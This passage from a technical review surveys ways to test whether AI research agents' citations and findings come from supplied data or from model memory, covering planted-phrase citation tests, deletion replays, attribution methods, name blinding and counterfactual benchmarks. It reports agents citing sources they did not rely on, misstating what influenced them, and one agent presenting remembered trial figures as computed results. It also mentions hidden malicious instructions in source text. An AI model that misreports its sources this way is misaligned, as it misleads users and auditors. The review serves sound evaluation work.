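4. The evaluator checks whether the model now cites the doctored passage for that phrase.

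The planted words carry no information on their own, so a model that cites what it used should ignore them. The researchers tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. When they planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited it 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These rates include only the reruns in which the original phrase reappeared, which made up 63% to 70% of all reruns.

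The abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but the experiment only measured how often the model cited a doctored document when one was present. It didn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations point to documents it didn't use. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may have cited both the doctored document and the original.

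### Repeating the experiment with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the doctored passage only by dropping its original source. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

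They also added a control. A model might cite the doctored passage even without the planted words, so the raw rate can overstate their effect. The remedy is to run the same passages without the words and subtract:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

For passages the model had retrieved but not cited, the second term is zero because removing the planted words restores the original input. With random sampling turned off, the model then repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. The researchers had to measure the control when they swapped in a passage from an unrelated question, and the model cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

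The control matters most when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. They chose these passages because they were cited, so if any citation of the passage counts, the rate without planting is 100%. The rate with planting is 79% to 90%, which would look alarming without the control. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the effect was 11% to 20%.

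These are the main results for the base model, using passages that it had retrieved but not cited:

| Dataset | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan report that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful in the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia. The combined rate is 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight. RAGTruth's rate is low, but Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether that is because it uses other web text or because its answers are longer.

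"Unfaithful" may also be too strong. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary did contain the words of the answer once they were planted there. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow those instructions, and they didn't check a sample by hand. The model may even have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and then put the wrong citation number after it. The experiment shows that the model sometimes cites a passage because it contains matching words, but it doesn't measure how many answers came from memory.

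### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded the agents when their final answers matched a reference, regardless of whether they cited the documents they used.

The training didn't produce any detectable improvement. Across the four datasets, the agents' rates ranged from 1.6 percentage points below the base model's to 4.3 points above it. The only statistically significant difference was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where 5.9% of citations moved, compared with 2.9% for the base model.

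The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Seven points is half the base rate on Natural Questions and more than the whole rate on RAGTruth. The agents had also been trained to run their own searches over several turns, but here they got five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, so the two sets of citations come from somewhat different questions. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial research agents.

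### Deleting a document and replaying the search

Planting evidence tests where a model puts its citations. To test whether a document affected the answer, an evaluator can delete the document and run the model again. This is harder with an agent, because a document can affect the agent's next search as well as the final text.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, give the example of an agent that has to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returns a passage identifying Linda Lingle as that governor. The passage doesn't mention her party, but the agent searches for her name next and finds the party in a second passage. The final answer might well cite only the second passage, in which case a check of the citations would miss the first, even though the agent needed it to know whose party to look up.

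The researchers ran a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent could search up to four times and read ten passages per search. For every passage it read, they kept the earlier steps, deleted that passage, and let the agent continue from there. They then compared the new run with the original on the quality of the final answer, how much relevant material the next query found, and how many turns the agent took.

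The score is the sum of the three differences, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A passage whose deletion changes nothing scores 1.4: 0.5 for the answer, 0.5 for the next query and 0.4 for the turns (the observed range for turns wasn't symmetrical). A score above 1.4 means deleting the passage made the run worse on balance.

They also measured how useful each passage was to a lone reader, a model that saw only the question and that passage. The measure was how much the passage improved the reader's answer compared with having no passage at all. The 23,322 observations divide as follows:

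| | Deleting it hurt the agent | Deleting it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a lone reader | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Did not help a lone reader | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The rank correlation between a passage's usefulness to a lone reader and its usefulness to the agent was −0.026, so the first is almost no help in predicting whether the agent needed the passage.

The 35.7% is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 3.3% of the observations helped the lone reader, so nearly every passage that mattered to the agent had to fall in that cell. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the cell would hold 35.6% if the two measures were unrelated. The reader was also very weak, with an average answer score of 0.017 out of 1 even when it had the passage. They repeated the analysis with two standard search-ranking scores in place of the reader, which spreads the passages more evenly. The cell then held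 27.2% and the correlation was still close to zero, although they had to leave out the 59% of observations where the two ranking scores disagreed.

The threshold for "hurt the agent" is also low. One extra turn is enough to push a passage over 1.4, even if the answer doesn't change. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved both the final answer and the next query. This could happen if many deletions just changed the agent's later steps, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better. The researchers turned off random sampling to reduce variation between runs, but a model can still respond differently to a slightly shorter input for reasons unrelated to the missing passage. Deleting some clearly irrelevant text would have shown how often that happens.

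Some evidence supports the explanation the paper gives in the Hawaii example. Names and terms concentrated in relevant passages appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant passages. But names in passages that mattered only to the agent appeared in the next query less often (3.2%) than names in passages that helped neither the agent nor the reader (4.5%). That comparison used a stricter cutoff, and the paper doesn't claim that the link holds for these passages. All of these results come from one small agent, and the paper doesn't claim that a different model would need the same passages.

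### Removing many sources at once

Deleting sources one at a time takes a separate run for each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number by removing random subsets. Their method keeps the model's original statement fixed and drops about half of the source sentences at random. It then calculates how likely the model would be to write the same statement from what remains. After repeating this with different subsets, it fits a simple equation:

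$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

Here *p* is the probability of the statement, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was removed. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much that sentence influenced the statement. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

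These weights measure how much a source influenced a statement, not whether the source supports it. A citation checker would find no source that supports the false claim that deaths in the South fell. ContextCite should give a high weight to the numbers the agent misread, which would help an auditor see what went wrong. If all the weights are close to zero, the statement may have come from the model's memory.

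The researchers also tested ContextCite in a case where they knew which text had changed the model's response. They had hidden malicious instructions in the source text, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Later methods require less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the model draws on each earlier word as it writes. Because averaging these weights is an unreliable guide to influence, the researchers use a set of removal experiments to learn which parts of the model to trust. They can then score a new answer without further removals. This method performs about as well as those that run new removals for every answer, with a fraction of the computation. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and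 colleagues, 2025) measures how far the model's word probabilities shift when a sentence is removed, which avoids fitting an equation.

ContextCite requires access to the model's probabilities, and the attention method requires access to its internal workings. Many commercial agents offer neither. These methods also explain a fixed piece of text by tracing it to material already in the model's context. Applied to the last step of the Hawaii search, they could give the Lingle passage a low score, because the agent would already have the passage that names the party.

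### Copies of the same fact

If two sources contain the same fact, deleting either one may not change the answer. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this misleads evaluators who work with long documents. For about a fifth of the questions they examined from one benchmark, the required fact also appeared outside the location marked as the source. Among questions about financial reports, this was true of 14 out of 26.

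They then gave four models six pages containing both the marked source and a copy. Of the questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly with nothing covered, it still got 86% right when they covered the marked source, but only 31% when they covered every copy too. Across the four models, between 41% and 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when only the marked source was covered but became wrong when the copies were covered too. An evaluator who covered only the marked source would wrongly conclude that these answers didn't depend on the document. The effect is large, though the samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model.

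Covering every copy shows whether the answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model read. Removing random subsets, as ContextCite does, doesn't identify the copy either. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on pages with copies, the marked source got only about a third of its normal score because the copies shared the credit. The scores of all the copies added up to about the normal total, so an evaluator should sum them before concluding that a fact had little influence.

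Finding the copies is hard to automate. A model that searched for them found about half of the pages that contained copies. Covering the copies it found closed 78% of the gap between covering only the marked source and covering everything.

Database researchers had a formal treatment of the same problem long before. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010), a row is a counterfactual cause of an answer if deleting it alone removes the answer. It is an actual cause if it would become a counterfactual cause after someone deleted certain other rows first. A row's responsibility is

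$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other rows that have to go first. Suppose an agent reports that both regions had an event in March. Row e5 is the only March event in the South, so its responsibility for the South's place in that answer is 1. The North has e1 and e2, so deleting e1 changes nothing until e2 is gone, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. Death totals are easier to test, because every row with at least one death changes the sum.

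An agent also copies query results into its notes. Once it has written "North: 10 in March, 20 in April" there, deleting the result table just before it writes the report will have little effect.

### Differences between runs

An agent may write a different report each time it runs, even with the same data. So if a claim disappears in a single replay, that is weak evidence that the deletion caused it to disappear.

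In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) benchmark models on repairing an agent's failed run by replacing one of its actions. They restore the run to the moment before that action, insert the replacement, and let the agent continue five times. They also run five continuations with the original action and subtract their success rate from that of the repaired runs, so the repair gets no credit for runs that would have succeeded anyway. The same design works for deleting cited evidence, where the control replays start from the same step with the evidence left in.

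Without this control, even a step that has no effect can look important. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a four-step process scored from 0 to 1. The first step has no effect on the score, while the second is a retrieval that goes well or badly at random and largely determines it. If the original run scored 1 and an evaluator redoes the first step and reruns everything after it, the average score is 0.5, because the retrieval is random again. Redoing the retrieval also gives an average of 0.5, so both steps appear to be worth half a point.

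Comparing each result with control replays separates the effects of individual steps. If the evaluator keeps the first step and reruns the rest, the average is 0.5, the same as in the control replays, so the first step's effect is zero. Keeping the successful retrieval raises the average to 0.95, so its effect is 0.45.

Mahale's solution is to reuse the same random draws in both runs, which makes the useless step's measured effect exactly zero. But the retrieval's measured effect is also zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel out. So a zero in a single run doesn't prove that a step had no influence. Mahale also objects to removing steps, because removing one puts the agent in a situation it wouldn't normally face, and prefers to redraw them.

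With five replays, an evaluator can detect only large effects. If a claim appears in 90% of reports when the agent has the evidence and 70% when it doesn't, the evaluator would need about 60 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### The cost of replaying

Suppose an agent runs 15 queries and then writes a report. Deleting the first result means replaying the 14 queries after it, deleting the second means replaying 13, and so on, for a total of 105. With five replays and five controls for each deletion, testing every result would take about 1,050 queries and 150 reports. Testing combinations of deletions, in case two results contain the same fact, would take many more.

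An evaluator can save most of the computation by keeping the queries fixed and rerunning only the final writing step. This shows whether a query result affected the wording of the report, but not whether it led the agent to make a later query. The evaluator could instead test only the few claims that a client would act on.

An agent's own account of what it relied on isn't reliable, though asking for one would take much less work. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to name the information their answers depended on. To test whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers removed it and asked each question four more times. When a model had adopted the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer at most once without it, and as not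 influential if the model gave it at least three times. They excluded cases with two.

Nine of the models acknowledged 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that hadn't influenced it. The best model's average accuracy across the two kinds of suggestion was 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Zhou and colleagues raised this average to 0.85–0.90 for four smaller models by training them on the results of such reruns. However, users' suggestions differ from query results, and a model trained only on suggestions became worse at acknowledging tool output.

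### Deleting query results

Deleting the rows from a copy of the database is safer than deleting only the result table, because every later query then reflects the change. An agent that gets only an empty result table may suspect a mistake and run the query again. If the second query returns the rows, the claim will survive and appear not to depend on them. The evaluator should also save the web pages from the original run and reuse them, or the agent may report something new because a page has changed.

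Provenance shows which rows to delete and what the agent should then report. If the evaluator deletes e3, for example, these are some possible results for the North:

| Reports with e3 deleted | Control reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths fell from 10 to 8 | Deaths doubled | The claim depended on the table |
| Deaths doubled | Deaths doubled | The claim came from memory, a web page or a copy of the old total |
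| Some mention the trend and some don't | Some mention the trend and some don't | The agent varies between runs, so the test needs more replays |

Deleting one event from a database the size of ACLED's would rarely change a total enough to alter the report, so the evaluator would have to delete all or most of the rows used to compute a number.

Deleting a row from a table of violent events implies that nothing happened, a side effect that deleting a passage of text usually doesn't have. If both e3 and e4 are gone, the agent could reasonably report that deaths in the North fell from 10 to zero. To remove the information without creating a new trend, the evaluator can delete the `deaths` column instead. The agent could then still count events, but the table would give it no basis for saying that deaths doubled.

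## Separating what the data showed from what the model already knew

Deleting the `deaths` column tests one claim. An evaluator can also remove the whole database and see how many findings the agent still reports. This is the simplest of four tests that help separate the data's contribution from the model's memory. The other three hide the names in the data, change its values, or replace it with generated data whose patterns the evaluator chose.

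### Running the agent without its data

Suppose a benchmark has 20 reference insights for a database. With the database, the agent reports 12 of them. When told to give its best guesses without the database, it reports 5, and 4 of those are among the 12.

| | Guessed without the data | Not guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the data | 4 | 8 |
| Not found with the data | 1 | 7 |

Recall falls from 60% to 25% without the data, a difference of 7 insights, but comparing the two lists of insights item by item is more informative. The agent reported 8 insights only when it had the data, so those probably needed it. It reported another 4 both with and without the data. It could have guessed these, but it may well have computed them from the database when it had access. Between 8 and 12 of the agent's 12 findings therefore came from the data, or 67% to 100%.

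After a single run without the data, an evaluator can be too confident that an insight needed the data. If the model would guess the insight 30% of the time, one run has a 70% chance of missing it, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the insight needed the data. With five runs, the chance of missing it every time falls to 17%.

The evaluator also has to decide what information the agent keeps in a run without the data. Column names can suggest findings, and so can a written description of the table, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' test. If the agent can still search the web, the run measures what is publicly available as well as what the model remembers. Running the agent both with and without web access would separate the two.

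*DiscoveryBench* (2024), a benchmark of hypotheses taken mostly from published research, includes a baseline of this kind. The model gets a research goal and a description of the dataset, and has to guess the hypothesis. These are the scores out of 100, next to those of a simple agent that writes all its analysis code in one go:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 preview | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without data | 0.0 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
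| With data | 15.5 | 16.3 | 12.1 |

GPT-4o scored zero because it declined to guess, so its score doesn't measure what it knew. Llama-3 did about as well without the data as with it, but it may have succeeded on different tasks in the two conditions, so the similar scores don't prove that it ignored the data when it had it.

A model can also guess well without remembering the study. One question in *DiscoveryBench* is how socioeconomic status affects college completion for females compared to males. The answer is that the effect is larger for females (0.4995 against 0.4467). The score depends on matching the context, the variables and the relationship between them. The question already states the first two, so the model only has to guess whether the effect is larger for females or males. A relationship that is right but vaguer than the reference gets half credit, so a correct guess without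 the coefficients might score about 50.

Newer models can also answer many questions without the data. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DSGym*, withheld three benchmarks' data files from the models. Performance fell by an average of 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 86.8% on DAEval. If these are relative drops, as they appear to be, the models kept more than half of their scores on the first two. Some of the questions barely need data, such as whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical.

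Another question was whether more migraine patients became pain-free after real or sham acupuncture. The agent searched its folders for the data and found none. It then recalled the trial from a statistics textbook, typed in the numbers (10 of 43 patients with real acupuncture and 2 of 46 with sham), and ran code that returned 23.26% and 4.35%. Because code computed these percentages, they would pass a check that every number in a report links to a computed value. An auditor would have to read the code to notice that it never opened a file.

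Nie and colleagues filter their benchmark by discarding any question that at least three of five models answer correctly without the data files. This makes sense for questions with open answers but is less reliable for multiple choice. If five models guess independently between two options, at least three will be right half the time, so the filter would discard half of the questions that need the data. It would also keep a question that only two of the five models had memorised.

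### Hiding the names

To test whether memory affects an agent's conclusions when the data is available, an evaluator can leave the data in place and hide what it is about. Removing the data can't show this.

Cuccarese calls his version epistemic blinding. He replaces every gene symbol or stock ticker with a code such as Gene_088 and shuffles the rows. Each name gets the same code in every table, so the model can still connect the tables. He gives the coded data to one session of a model and the same data with the real names to another, then translates the codes back and compares the two answers.

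In his main experiment, Claude ranked the 20 best drug targets out of 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers. It had seven numerical features for each gene, such as how often the gene is mutated, and instructions to use only those. On average, 16% of the top 20 differed between the coded and named versions. This was 10% for both leukaemia and colorectal cancer, 20% for pancreatic cancer, and 25% for glioblastoma, a brain cancer for which the features distinguished the genes least clearly. Both versions included all 11 targets with approved drugs.

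KRAS, one of the best-known cancer genes, ranked fifth for colorectal cancer when labeled with a code and first when labeled with its name. With the name visible, Claude justified the choice by citing the gene's "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs against it already exist, which is not in the table. In glioblastoma, the gene DPP8 fell from third to ninth when its name was shown, although it had the strongest combined signal from three of the features.

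Cuccarese also had the model pick the 20 most attractive value investments from about 500 large US companies, both with the tickers hidden and with them visible. Across five random seeds, an average of 7 of the 20 picks (35%) differed between the two conditions.

### How much would have changed anyway?

Like the deletion tests, this comparison needs a control. To find out how much of the 16% or 35% is due to the names, we would need to know how much the list changes between two runs with the names visible, or between two with them hidden. Cuccarese reports neither. He ran the test once per condition for each cancer, and for each of the five seeds in the stock test he compared a coded run with a named one. The difference between conditions was stable across those seeds, at 6 to 8 picks, but we can't tell from this how much of it is chance.

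The missing control could matter a lot. The 16% is just over three genes per list. If two named runs also differed by three genes, hiding the names would have barely changed which genes made the top 20. If two runs of the stock test differed by three picks, the names would account for about four of the seven changes.

Cuccarese argues that the changes are systematic because famous names tend to move up the list. Two stocks moved up in four of the five comparisons when their tickers were visible. But a stock that is equally likely to move up or down has about a 19% chance of moving up in at least four of five comparisons. Each pair of lists contains about 27 different stocks, so we should expect a few to do this by chance. The remark about existing RAS drugs is better evidence, because random variation could not produce it from the table. It shows that Claude used its memory in that answer,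 but not that memory moved KRAS up four places.

### Names that leak and names that matter

A model can sometimes identify a gene or company from its data even when the name is hidden. Cuccarese points out that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies KRAS, and that market value and sector can identify most of the largest companies. For the stock test, he adjusted the figures by sector to make the companies harder to recognise. But the prompt for KRAS included the gene's mutation frequency, so the model may still have recognised it.

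There is some evidence that the model recognised KRAS even when the gene's name was coded. In one table of justifications, the explanation for the coded gene mentions mutations in the "GTPase domain", a part of the protein that the seven features don't cover. (The paper gives the mutation frequency as 42.1% in one place and 38% in another.) If the model recognised KRAS in both versions, the comparison would understate how much its memory mattered.

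Conflict data would also reveal a country's identity. An agent could recognise Ukraine from a huge rise in shelling in February 2022, even if the evaluator replaced the country's name with a code.

Hiding names can also remove information that the agent should use. Cuccarese gives the example of drug names ending in "-mab", which indicates a monoclonal antibody. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict credit downgrades from financial texts. Researchers often anonymise such texts because a model trained after the event may already know which companies got into trouble. The models predicted downgrades significantly better from the original texts than from the anonymised ones, and Wu and colleagues conclude that knowledge of later events doesn't explain the difference. Masking names and numbers had removed useful information and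 changed how the models interpreted the rest of the text.

A report written with coded names can differ from one written with real names because the agent lost context, as well as because it couldn't use what it already knew. An agent that sees only Region_03 and Region_07 can't tell that they share a border or search the web for either one. Blinding works best for the part of the research that uses only the database.

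An alternative is to give each entity another entity's name. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) exchanges names of the same type between texts, so that the model reads an ordinary-looking document but can't connect it to the real events. Telling the model to ignore what it knows is easier but less effective. The paper cites an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa in which instructions to use only information up to a certain date didn't fully remove the effect of later knowledge.

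If an evaluator swapped names in the gene table, KRAS would appear beside another gene's numbers. A model that still ranked KRAS first would be relying on the name rather than the numbers.

### Making the data disagree with memory

In the invented case with 20 insights, 4 findings were undecided because the agent could produce them with or without the data. More runs without the data can't show where these findings came from, so the evaluator alters the rows behind each one to change the correct answer, then runs the agent again. If the new report matches the new values for 3 of them and repeats the old finding for the fourth, then probably 11 of the original 12 findings came from the data.

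Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, built a benchmark called ContraTable. They took a database of football players, clubs, countries and transfers, and made a second version with facts that conflict with the real world. For example, they swapped capitals between countries and stadiums between clubs, and slightly changed players' heights and dates of birth. They kept the links between tables the same and changed related fields, such as country names and country codes, together. They asked 214 matched questions about each version, with the tables pasted into the prompt. They told the models to use only those tables but didn't tell them which version they had.

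These are some of the results, with accuracy on the real data first and accuracy on the altered data second:

| Model | Look up one cell | Join tables, then look up | Combine or compare rows across tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98% → 100% | 95% → 89% | 95% → 89% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 95% → 85% | 77% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98% → 97% | 90% → 70% | 66% → 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% → 69% | 78% → 35% | 41% → 31% |

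When a question depended on a single altered cell, the better models almost always reported the false value in it. They were less reliable when they had to combine tables. If a question asks for the capital of a player's country, for example, a model might correctly read in one table that the player is French and then write "Paris", although the altered country table gives another city.

Wang and Liu conclude that the gap grows as the reasoning gets harder. But of the ten models, only GPT-5.4-Mini had a gap that grew at both steps, from 0 to 10.13 to 18.92 percentage points. Six of the others had their largest gap on the middle level. This is partly because weaker models had less accuracy to lose on the hardest questions. That doesn't explain Gemini's results, since it did equally well on the two harder levels with real data and lost about the same amount of accuracy on each.

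The gap may also include ordinary mistakes on altered questions, so it isn't a direct count of remembered answers. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and found that many relied on real-world knowledge. A better measure would be the share of wrong answers that match the original database. The researchers plan to check this and to add a baseline without tables.

Similar failures occur with text. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested models on multi-step questions with premises that conflicted with what the models had learned. The models often relied on their stored knowledge alone. Simple additional training didn't reliably fix this, and it often damaged that knowledge.

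An agent that queries a database should be less prone to this problem, because the database software performs the joins and returns the altered capital regardless of what the model remembers. The model's memory can still affect which query the agent writes and how it describes the result. For example, an agent might filter for a player's real nationality and get no rows, or dismiss a surprising total as an error.

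This last possibility limits what tests with altered data can show about ordinary use. An agent may rely on a table that matches the model's prior knowledge but discount one that conflicts with it. If the agent can search the web, it may also find reports that contradict the altered table and reasonably trust them instead. The test would then count repeating the old finding as a failure, even though the agent was right to doubt the database.

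### Patterns that the evaluator invented

If the evaluator generates the whole database, the model has no real version to remember. *DiscoveryBench* includes 903 tasks of this kind, along with tasks that use real data. A language model proposes a topic, a hypothesis and a formula that connects the columns, and software fills in the rows. However, another model might guess the hypothesis without querying the data, because a pattern proposed by a language model may be quite conventional.

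*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by including patterns that go against expectations. Its 58 questions are about three fictional companies, including a clothing brand whose customers golf, fish, sail, practise martial arts or walk with heavy packs. The customers who fish especially like the down jacket because they wear it for ice fishing. No table records which sport a customer does or which product a review is about, so the agent has to work out both from the review text. An agent that falls back on standard retail customer segments will produce statistics about groups that don't exist in this data.

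The best-scoring agent overall, Snowflake's CoCo running on GPT 5.6 Sol, averaged 0.82 out of 1 across all three companies and 0.97 on the clothing questions. The clothing score is good evidence that an agent can get nearly all its findings from the data, since neither memory of the brand nor common sense about jackets would have been enough.

The lowest scores were on a travel agency's advertisements, where the five agents averaged between 0.42 and 0.70. In the generated world, a polished style has no direct effect on clicks, but the agency uses it more often for popular subjects such as festivals, so polished ads get more clicks overall. An agent that reports that polished images work better may have compared the averages without relying on memory. Kłeczek and colleagues attribute 51.5% of lost points across the benchmark to misread requirements. A low score on generated data is therefore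 weak evidence that an agent relied on what it already knew.

Generated data can also support a conclusion that isn't in the rule used to generate it. Comparing only ads with the same subject reduces the gap in clicks from 8.35% to 3.88%. An agent that reported the remaining gap would be describing the rows accurately, even though the rule includes no such effect. Evaluators should therefore calculate the expected answer from the generated rows as well as from the rule.

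Kłeczek and colleagues had experts compare samples of the generated material with human-made examples, and revised the material until the experts could barely tell the two apart. They didn't ask experts to confirm that the distributions were realistic. But testing an agent on even a perfectly realistic fictional company wouldn't show whether it relies on memory when analysing a real one. An agent may analyse an invented clothing brand carefully because its training data contained nothing about the brand, then rely on old news from that training data when it analyses Apple.

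### True facts that the agent never read

For DDR-Bench, which uses real databases, Liu and colleagues looked for remembered facts directly. They sampled 1,850 insights from ten models and compared each one with everything the agent had in front of it, including its instructions, its reasoning, its queries and their results. They counted an insight if it contained a fact that was correct but that nobody could have inferred from those inputs. These are the rates for five of the models:

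| Model | Company accounts | Wearable sensors | Hospital records | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.82% | 0% | 0% | 0.61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2.86% | 0.95% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.98% | 1.11% | 6.15% | 4.08% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 7.69% | 0% | 9.09% | 5.59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.95% | 3.85% | 5.26% | 5.69% |

The ten models' averages range from 0.61% to 5.69%, and two are above 5%. The paper's text doesn't match its table, because it describes the rate as zero for most models and below 5% for the rest. Of the 30 individual rates, 12 are zero and eight are above 5%.

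The individual rates are also imprecise, because each combination of model and database had only about 60 insights on average. If an evaluator finds no remembered facts in 60 insights, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The table is good evidence that such insights are uncommon, but it can't reliably rank the models.

In some of the hospital cases, agents added drugs to medication lists that had been cut off. The records are anonymous, so the models were presumably applying general medical knowledge, which means a model can fill a gap from memory without having seen the particular record. The audit's definition covers only correct additions. If an agent had made the same kind of guess but added a common drug that the patient didn't take, the audit wouldn't have counted it.

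The definition also leaves out every case where memory and data agree. If an agent remembers that a company's revenue fell, and a query result shows the fall, an auditor can infer the claim from the result and won't count it. Including the model's reasoning among the inputs may have hidden other cases, because an agent could recall an acquisition in its reasoning and repeat it in the insight, which an auditor might then treat as derivable. The rates are therefore best read as the share of insights with a visible, correct addition from memory, and the share that memory influenced could be much higher.

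### Memory can change the emphasis without adding a fact

The audit found additions in 0.61% to 5.69% of insights, while 16% or 35% of a list changed in the blinding experiment. Some of those changes may be chance, but both results could be right even if none were, because they measure different things. The audit checks for facts that the agent added, whereas blinding can also detect a change in how much weight the agent gives to facts in the data.

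Suppose the events table had a third region, the East, where deaths rose from 4 in March to 16 in April, while deaths in the North rose from 10 to 20. An agent that has read a lot of news about the North might open its report with the North and mention the East in a single line near the end. Every number would be correct, and an auditor could derive each one from a query result. If the regions were renamed, the agent might lead with the East, where deaths rose more in both absolute terms (by 12 rather than 10) and relative terms (quadrupling rather than doubling).

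Ranking leaves a lot of room for what the model already knows to influence the result. The gene table doesn't specify how to weigh a high mutation frequency against a strong signal in another feature, so the model has to decide. In Cuccarese's experiment, the lists differed most for glioblastoma, where the features gave the least guidance. An insight about one patient or company in DDR-Bench usually describes what a query returned, which leaves the model less to decide. But the agent still chooses which tables to query, and what it remembers may affect that choice without leaving any sign in the insights an auditor reads.

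An evaluator auditing the answer would catch the remark about covalent RAS inhibitors, because the table contains nothing about drugs. But if prior knowledge had led Claude to rank KRAS first and Claude had mentioned only its mutation frequency, the evaluator would have found no claim from outside the table. To detect that influence, an evaluator has to compare rankings made with the gene names visible and hidden, and run each version several times to see how much the rankings vary between identical runs.

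## Why human judgements differ from recall and grounding scores

Readers also respond to emphasis, and they may care more about a report's argument than about where its facts came from. In *DataSTORM*, Liu and colleagues asked journalists to rate reports from the DataSTORM agent and from OpenAI Deep Research with the raw data files. DataSTORM's database-use ratio was almost three times as high, but the journalists only slightly preferred its reports, and that preference could be due to chance.

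### The journalists' ratings

The researchers recruited ten people with experience in investigative reporting, who had worked in journalism for an average of 13.3 years. Two of them evaluated each of the 20 conflict topics, for 40 evaluations in all. Each evaluator first read a neutral description of the topic and the ACLED expert's article about it, then read the two agents' reports without knowing which agent had written which. For each topic, one evaluator read DataSTORM's report first and the other read it second.

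They rated both reports from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of newsworthiness. The last three columns count the evaluations in which DataSTORM's report got the higher rating, OpenAI's did, or the two tied. (One evaluator didn't rate originality for one topic.)

| Aspect | DataSTORM | OpenAI Deep Research | DataSTORM higher | OpenAI higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.05 | 2.21 | 24 | 4 | 11 |
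| Conflict and stakes | 3.83 | 3.43 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Public interest | 3.50 | 3.30 | 13 | 8 | 19 |
| Institutional significance | 3.58 | 3.45 | 12 | 7 | 21 |
| Human consequences | 2.88 | 2.75 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| Public impact | 3.60 | 3.58 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| Follow-up potential | 3.38 | 3.38 | 11 | 11 | 18 |

Only the difference in originality was statistically significant. DataSTORM got the higher originality rating 24 times and the lower one only 4 times, which is very unlikely to be chance, even though one of seven comparisons could easily pass a significance test by luck. DataSTORM scored higher on six of the seven aspects, as Liu and colleagues point out, but its lead on public impact was 0.02 points.

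The journalists also compared the reports on the strength of their thesis and angle. They preferred DataSTORM's report to OpenAI's in 23 of 40 comparisons (57.5%). If we treat the evaluations as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 71%, so the journalists may have had no real preference. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each journalist evaluated several topics and two journalists read each pair of reports.

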